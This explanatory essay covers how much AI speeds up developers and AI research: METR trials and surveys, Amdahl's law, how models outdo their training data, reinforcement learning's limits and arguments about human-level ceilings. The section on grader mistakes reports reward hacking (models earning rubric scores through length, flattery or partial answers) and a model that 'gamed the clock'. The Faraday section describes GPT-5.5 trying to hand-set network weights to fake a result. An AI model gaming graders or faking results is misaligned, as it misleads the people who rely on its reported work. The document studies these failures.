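Sixteen people are too few to settle how AI affects developers in general. One reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, results from new trials with the same AI could plausibly range from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase. The reanalysis put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

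The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used models from early 2025 and many had little practice with them. But they also misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because much of the newer evidence is self-reported.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, along with reasons not to rely on them. The confidence intervals below show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

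| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect. However, METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit, because it tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI.

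Between 30% and 50% of the developers also didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

A trial can miss even a very large effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55. If the developer keeps the five faster tasks out of the trial, it will find no benefit.

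METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Working hours had become hard to count because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

One way around the problem is to use records of how long tasks took people before they had AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests this, but notes that the tasks must not be in the models' training data. Suitable records are limited, and a task that took an engineer a day in 2022 may no longer be typical of the job.

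### A trial in which everyone has AI

In November 2026, METR piloted a study design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helped most.

Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

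The 1.8 figure is the uplift from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task than they would have been alone, the total uplift from Fable 5 was more than 1.8. The figure measures how much faster participants worked, so their final scripts weren't necessarily 1.8 times as fast. The easy improvements usually come first in this kind of work, so a person who reaches a given result in half the time may gain much less from the remaining hours.

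The task also suits agents because a script's running time is easy to measure. Fable 5 would probably save a researcher less time on a project where it's unclear what a good result looks like. The pilot covered a single task, and METR published it as a preliminary note, so 1.8 is a first estimate even for this type of work.

### Doing tasks faster and doing more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times. One of these questions was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them.

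Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. A researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, where AI doesn't help, and the other ten using AI to build interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. That week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she worked 3.25 times as fast. But without AI she would never have spent 100 hours on charts. If the charts are worth the same as 20 hours of her usual work, she produced 50 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, 1.25 times as much as she would have without AI.

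METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on old tasks (those people would have done anyway), uplift on new tasks (those they do because they have AI) and uplift in value. In this example the three figures are 1, 3.25 and 1.25, and all are correct.

The same problem affects estimates from records of agents at work. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees and estimated how long an engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. METR treats these figures as an upper bound. They cover only the tasks people gave to an agent, and some of those may not have been worth doing by hand.

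The survey's lower figures for value may also be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

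Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two findings could both be right, because the trial covered different people and a narrower kind of work. But the gap between them is a reason for some scepticism about the median estimate of a 2-fold increase for March 2026, which came from the same question.

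### Amdahl's law

Even a correct figure for one part of a job says little about the whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers that split a calculation among many processors, since the parts that can't be split limit the total gain. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

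Suppose a project needs 40 hours of coding and ten hours of deciding what to build and discussing it with colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes four hours. The other ten hours stay the same, so the project takes 14 hours instead of 50. The whole project is only about 3.6 times faster (50 / 14), even though AI made 80% of the work ten times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is ten times faster | Whole project if that share takes no time |
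|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

The ten hours of work that AI didn't speed up were a fifth of the original project and are more than two-thirds of the shortened one. Doubling the speed of coding again would save two hours, as would making the rest of the work 25% faster.

AI can also add work. If somebody has to spend five hours checking the code, the project takes 19 hours and the speedup falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times. This is one reason a developer can write code ten times faster with AI but get only a little more done in a week.

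### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argued that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x.

The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb–Douglas production function:

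U = M^β

Here U is the uplift, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa took β to be about one half, which gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code.

Amdahl's law would put a lower cap on the speedup. It assumes a fixed mix of work, in which each piece of code needs a set amount of thinking, discussion and experiment. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double the output of everything, including code. Since code output rose eightfold, the mix must have changed. Researchers now write more code for each hour of other work, presumably because they find some use for the extra code.

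The value of the extra code depends on how well code can replace other work, so Kwa varied that assumption. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and experiments, researchers would cut their coding time to about 17% of the total, and AI would have to make coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time on it, and AI would only have to make coding 4.8 times faster. The estimated uplift is almost the same in both cases, at 2.75 and 2.91. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when Kwa assumed instead that AI helps much more with unimportant code than with important code.

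The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for each task when they could use AI, plausibly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. Using a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate of uplift to about two. Some of the code may be barely useful, such as a tool for visualising a project's task list. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

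Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to inferring so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Putting that into Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

Kwa's central estimate is a multiplier of 2.5. The argument strongly supports the claim that AI code has raised researchers' output substantially, but it gives weaker support for a doubling, because two fairly ordinary corrections are enough to bring the figure below two. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

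### From faster researchers to faster research

An AI company also needs computing power to run experiments and train models, so doubling its researchers' output doesn't double the pace of its progress. One rule of thumb that Kwa cites, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

speed-up in research and development = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times faster. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are rough guesses, but the formula helps explain why a company can report large gains in individual employees' productivity but much smaller gains in overall progress.

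In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, going by the median response, but in April the company said AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain in productivity would have more than doubled that progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, the staff's estimate means the company would gain as much from AI as from having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. The staff were more likely describing how fast they finished tasks, as METR's respondents did when they reported a threefold gain in speed.

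METR later spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of the speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on a combined index of benchmark scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

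Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Kwa's simplest estimate implies a similar figure, 1.8, but both numbers depend on so much guesswork that the agreement may be a coincidence.

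Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects to how Anthropic described its progress. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

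### What holds researchers back

Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. That matches the tests in which agents could run hundreds of experiments but chose poor ones. *Does AI speed up research?* also names judgement as a bottleneck, and argues that it is hard to train because nobody can rerun a science's history to see which ideas would have worked. The best researchers have much better judgement than average ones, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the output. Adding agents may have a similarly limited effect if they all propose the same mediocre experiments.

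Computing power is another limit, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes that then occupies thousands of chips for days. Growth in computing power also makes uplift harder to measure. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher, for example, may partly reflect this growth. According to Kwa, computing power at AI companies is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up research about 1.6-fold a year even if AI didn't help.

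People also need time to check what agents produce. GitHub's team finished its new runtime so quickly partly because no human read all of the code. A team that read all of it would have gained much less from the same agents. In laboratory science, waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond can take longer than either checking or computing.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is compatible with Amdahl's law, because the limit on the overall speedup rises as AI becomes able to speed up more of the work. If AI could speed up 95% of a project instead of 80%, the maximum speedup for the whole project would rise from fivefold to twentyfold. Making agents write code faster would do little by comparison, so further gains depend mostly on whether agents get better at choosing experiments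 and checking results.

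## How can a machine become better than the people it learns from?

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. A system that copies people exactly, mistakes included, generally can't do better than they do, but a model can surpass its sources in several ways. Most of these require a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that three experts answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

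0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when each expert is wrong more often than right. If each of the eleven is independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

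A model that learns from many people can take something like a vote among them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated this with chess. They trained small language models on records of online games, leaving out players above a rating cutoff. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules. They reached a rating of about 1500 whether the cutoff was 1000 or 1300.

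The effect depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how closely its choices follow those probabilities. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies this mixture and blunders 60% of the time. Near zero, it almost always picks the most popular move, which here is the good one.

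Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its sources, because its results are the average of theirs. So the objection holds for exact imitation. At low temperature, the chess models improved mostly by avoiding bad mistakes in a few positions.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra, random mistakes, and that a vote can remove those mistakes. The moves in the third model's training games varied less, so a vote had less to correct.

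Even the improved models were slightly weaker than the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish that the researchers tested. A vote can find the best move that people commonly play, but not one that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Learning from results

A system can find such solutions if it learns from results instead of examples. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. It had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations. It then adjusted its neural network to favour the moves that came out best in the search and to predict the winner more accurately.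 After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

Go is unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The rules determine who won, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and a system that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. AlphaZero soon succeeded with the same method in chess and shogi, which share these advantages.

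Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, with a verifier in place of the rules of a game. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common method called GRPO. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, say eight. A program gives each solution a score of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

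advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the correct ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely. The training process limits the size of each adjustment, then moves on to the next problem.

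Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can learn a method that no person would have used. But somebody usually has to supply an answer or a set of tests for each new problem. Proof checkers are an exception because they need only the theorem's statement.

With this formula, the model learns nothing when all eight solutions are wrong, because every score equals the average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. The model therefore learns most from problems it can already solve some of the time.

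### Searching through many attempts

Search can produce better results without changing the model. Suppose a model finds a working solution once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. A computer with a verifier can then pick it out automatically, so a person doesn't have to read through what could be thousands of failures.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches more efficiently by building on its best attempts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person writes instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the new versions. It adds the best correct ones to the pool of programs it builds on, and the cycle repeats. The system also keeps some variety in the pool,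 because a program that scores slightly worse may lead to a better one later.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit design and code for multiplying matrices. The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

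People still have to define the goal, which can be much of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months learning which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. An error in the evaluator, which scores each program, would misdirect the search however many programs it tried.

### Breadth, speed and copies

A person can master one or two fields, while a model learns from the written work of nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that this breadth helps in a simple case, where each expert is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere. A model there that learns from all the experts and picks its most likely answer will beat each of them on questions from several areas. Google's AI co-scientist used its breadth to connect published findings about viral tails into a correct hypothesis.

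A model can make more attempts than people can because it works faster and can be copied. Sumner had about 64 copies of Claude working on Bun at once. Training one model also trains every copy of it, whereas each new engineer needs years of education.

However, copies of a model tend to share the same misconceptions, so a vote among a thousand of them may be little better than asking one. Similarly, Yang and colleagues warn that training a model by rewarding it for agreeing with its own other answers can reinforce a shared mistake. Copies help most when they try different things and something outside the model checks the results.

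### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model better at using those it already has. In the second case, the model's abilities still depend on what it learned from human data.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, did better with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

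In another run, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The model became more reliable at approaches that usually worked, but lost some rarer ones that solved other problems.

Base models could have been guessing the right answers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that a base model had solved in one set, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that researchers should check the reasoning in such comparisons, and that the training does promote correct reasoning. But better reasoning on problems the base model could already solve would not be a new ability in Yue's sense.

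Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that use tools in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They gave models 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. Some problems required two searches, with the second depending on the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who directed the film. They also trained a version to imitate expert solutions to the same problems used for reinforcement learning.

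| Type of problem (100 of each) | Base model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved five problems that the base model did not, and missed one that the base model solved. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that it outperformed the model trained to imitate experts. It solved nine problems that the imitator did not and missed only one that the imitator solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. So on these problems, learning from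 results probably worked better than copying experts.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its trained search agent did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few, since Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) found that training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. The test was small, however, and did not include longer and more varied training. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports that other researchers say such training does extend a model's abilities.

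There is better evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 30 billion weights got 78% right, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models reused parts of earlier solutions in larger puzzles and in arrangements they had not seen.

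Reinforcement learning has limits. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen two operations only separately scored 0% on tasks that combined them, and reinforcement learning didn't help. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate skills rarely taught a model to combine them or to find a new strategy. These failures fit the GRPO formula, in which a model learns nothing from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds.

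Most of these experiments used small models and much less training than the leading companies can afford, so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems. The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because a model that reliably does what it used to do once in 256 attempts is far more useful, and its rare successes may already have been better than most people's work. Training on problems the model can only just solve may then enable it to solve harder ones. Claude could not have copied its part of the Riemann hypothesis proof from a human proof, because none existed, but this doesn't show how much of Claude's ability to produce it came from reinforcement learning.

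### What happens when the grader makes mistakes

For work without a verifier, developers can have an AI model grade each answer against a rubric and use the grade as the reward. This could still make a model better than the people it learns from, because judging work is often easier than producing it. An editor who couldn't write a good novel can often tell which of two drafts is better.

But the grader will sometimes give bad answers high scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including these bad ones, so a grading mistake that affects few answers at the start can affect many by the end.

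In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the grader had just started crediting and calculated how often all three models on a stronger panel disagreed with the grader.

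| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. For example, a rubric might require a drug's dose and its main risk, and the grader might give full credit for the dose alone. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved at first but later lost a quarter of its gain, even as its training score kept rising.

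A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. The model raised its score at the expense of the goal, as Fable 5 did when it gamed the clock in the CIFAR-10 contest.

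Graders also have biases that a rubric doesn't mention. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, flattery and assurances that the answer is good. If adding flattery is easier than improving the answer, training will favour flattery.

Developers can detect some of this by having a stronger model grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats rising scores from the training grader and falling scores from the stronger one as a warning sign. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random in each round of training, so that the model never optimizes for the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubrics before training starts. These methods can help, but developers who already train with the best available grader have no stronger one to check it against.

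### Faraday: training a model to replicate research

Faraday, an agent from the company Inherent, is the most relevant test so far of whether rubrics can teach research judgement. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents 310 tasks created from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to rerun the experiment and produce the figure, often on a smaller scale than the original. It can use only a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. It has to decide what it can leave out without making the experiment meaningless.

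Faraday has 27 billion weights and directs GPT-5.5, a far larger model that writes code for it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated. GPT-5.5 also acted as the judge, and could inspect and rerun the agent's code and compare the result with the original figure. During training, Falck and colleagues averaged three gradings of each attempt. They also had the judge assess which steps had contributed most to the result, and training collapsed without this assessment.

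Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of new tasks from scientific papers. On the new tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Faraday had coding help from GPT-5.5, but that can't explain its lead, because the same small model had the same help before training and did worse than all the others. Automatically improving the instructions for GPT-5.5 barely narrowed the gap.

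Some of what Faraday learned looks like research judgement. One paper showed that a neural network could learn precise timing. When training failed at first, GPT-5.5 tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether the network could learn. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

Faraday couldn't see the rubrics, which made them harder to exploit. But the judge that scored the final comparison had also trained Faraday, so part of the lead may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The judge's rankings also matched those of human experts only modestly. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the correlation was 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two experts was only slightly higher, at 0.30.

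In a separate blind comparison, experts ranked Faraday's work above both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues had picked only cases in which the judge had given Faraday a clear lead, so the result supports the judge's most confident verdicts but doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average. No researchers attempted the tasks under the same limits, so it is unknown whether Faraday is better than a person at this work.

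Rubrics can therefore probably improve an agent's judgement, at least when the judge has a published result to compare with. For an original experiment there would be no published result, so training would keep reinforcing any mistakes the judge made.

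## Is there a ceiling below human level on any skill that can be learned?

Nobody has found a skill that people can learn but machines can't, even in principle. The best reason to doubt that one exists is that experts are physical systems that learned what they know. This doesn't show that today's methods will give machines every such skill, or how much that would cost. On some tasks there is a limit to how well any person or machine could do, and in forecasting people may already be close to it.

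### The no-ceiling argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People have the skill.
2. They acquired it through examples, practice and feedback.
3. The brain is a physical system, and a machine can reproduce the workings that matter for the skill, or equal them in some other way.
4. Nothing marks human level as a maximum.

If people have a skill and a machine can match the brain processes behind it, no law of nature prevents machines from reaching human level at that skill. If human level isn't the maximum, machines can also exceed it.

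The idea that machines could learn skills much as people do goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing suggested that programmers could write something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to write down everything an adult knows. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the third premise in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means copying its internal processes closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Emulation is only a fallback, since a machine can often do a job by a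 different method. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat grandmasters without copying their brains.

Chalmers also defends something like the fourth premise. The laws of physics may limit intelligence, but he sees no reason to expect that limit to fall exactly at human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal and gets a few decades of practice. These constraints of human biology don't determine how well it is possible to play Go or design a bridge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and kept improving past human level.

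Individual tasks can still have a maximum level of performance. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when both players are careful, so a perfect machine can only tie with a competent child. This limit comes from the rules of the game, and people have already reached it.

### Possible, learnable and affordable

People draw at least three different conclusions from this argument, and they need different support.

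| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine with the skill is possible | Premises 1 and 3 |
| A machine could learn the skill | Premises 1 to 3, plus a machine with a suitable starting structure and enough examples, practice and feedback |
| Present methods can get there at a bearable cost | All of the above, plus evidence about today's data, training methods and computing power |

People start with a brain that evolution took billions of years to shape, and what they can learn depends on it. A chimpanzee raised in a human family sees many of the same examples as the children but never learns algebra. Human learning therefore shows only that a skill can be learned by something with a human brain. A machine needs a substitute for what evolution provided, and human learning alone doesn't show whether training on the written work of millions of people is good enough.

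The argument is even less useful for estimating how much computing power or time human-level AI will need. Turing guessed that by about 2000, a computer with a billion bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, could pass for a person in at least 30% of five-minute conversations. Faraday, the agent that learned to replicate research papers, has 27 billion weights and is considered small today. Chalmers expected human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Both could be right about what is possible, but their estimates wouldn't help an employer plan for next year.

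The objections also differ in which conclusion they challenge. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts most of them into three kinds. Some critics think that no ordinary computer could do the task. Others think that a computer could do it, but would take impossibly long. A third group thinks that a program for the task could exist, but that a language model could never learn it from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of objections are really this third claim about learning, even when they sound more sweeping.

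### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that computers can't equal the mind comes from mathematical logic. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For each such system, he showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". A consistent system can't prove it, so the statement is true.

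In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas argued that this separates minds from machines. A machine that proves theorems follows such a system, so it can't prove that system's Gödel statement, but a person who understands the construction can see that the statement is true. Lucas concluded that for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, a person can do something it can't.

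The mathematician Roger Penrose gave a more careful version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a single algorithm produced everything mathematicians can establish, and they could know it was sound, meaning it never proves anything false. They would then know that its Gödel statement was true, although the algorithm couldn't prove it. That contradicts the assumption that the algorithm produced everything they can establish. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding doesn't come from any algorithm mathematicians could know to be sound, and that the brain probably relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

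Turing had answered the basic objection eleven years before Lucas published it. He agreed that every particular machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human mind is free of them. People often get things wrong too. A person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines, because another machine may be able to prove what the first couldn't.

Later critics pointed out that a person can be sure the Gödel statement is true only if they are sure the system is consistent, which can be very hard to know. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on axioms that seemed safe until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. An algorithm that described a mathematician's brain would be far more complicated than Frege's axioms. A person can establish for certain only that the Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine using the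 same system can prove that too.

Penrose's version also doesn't rule out that mathematicians use an algorithm that is slightly unreliable, or too complicated for them to know that it is sound. He found this implausible, but it seems a fair description of both brains and trained neural networks.

Even if Penrose is right about physics, he has ruled out only ordinary computers. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in another sense. Engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain. In practice, the question hardly affects expert work. Lean checks proofs by fixed rules, and those rules were enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

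### Skills that nobody can put into rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people don't follow rules. A learner changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding must have left him little attention for working out variations.

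Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote the rules. Neural networks avoid that problem because they learn from examples, so he and his brother later extended the objection. They argued that any set of examples fits many possible generalisations, and that a network would pick the ones people pick only if it shared people's sense of what matters. In their view, that sense comes from human needs, emotions and a body that can get hurt.

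Language models are strong evidence against the general claim that machines need bodies, since they have none and still generalise well enough to write software that people use. The claim is more plausible for skills that depend on touch and movement. The MIT students who built jet engines complained about AI's poor understanding of physical objects, and text may be a bad way to learn about them. But with enough funding, a machine can have sensors, hands and years of practice. So for these skills, the claim is a good reason to doubt that present methods will be enough, but a much weaker reason to think that no machine could learn them.

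The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. If experts can't explain what they know, nobody can program it and a model can't learn it from text.

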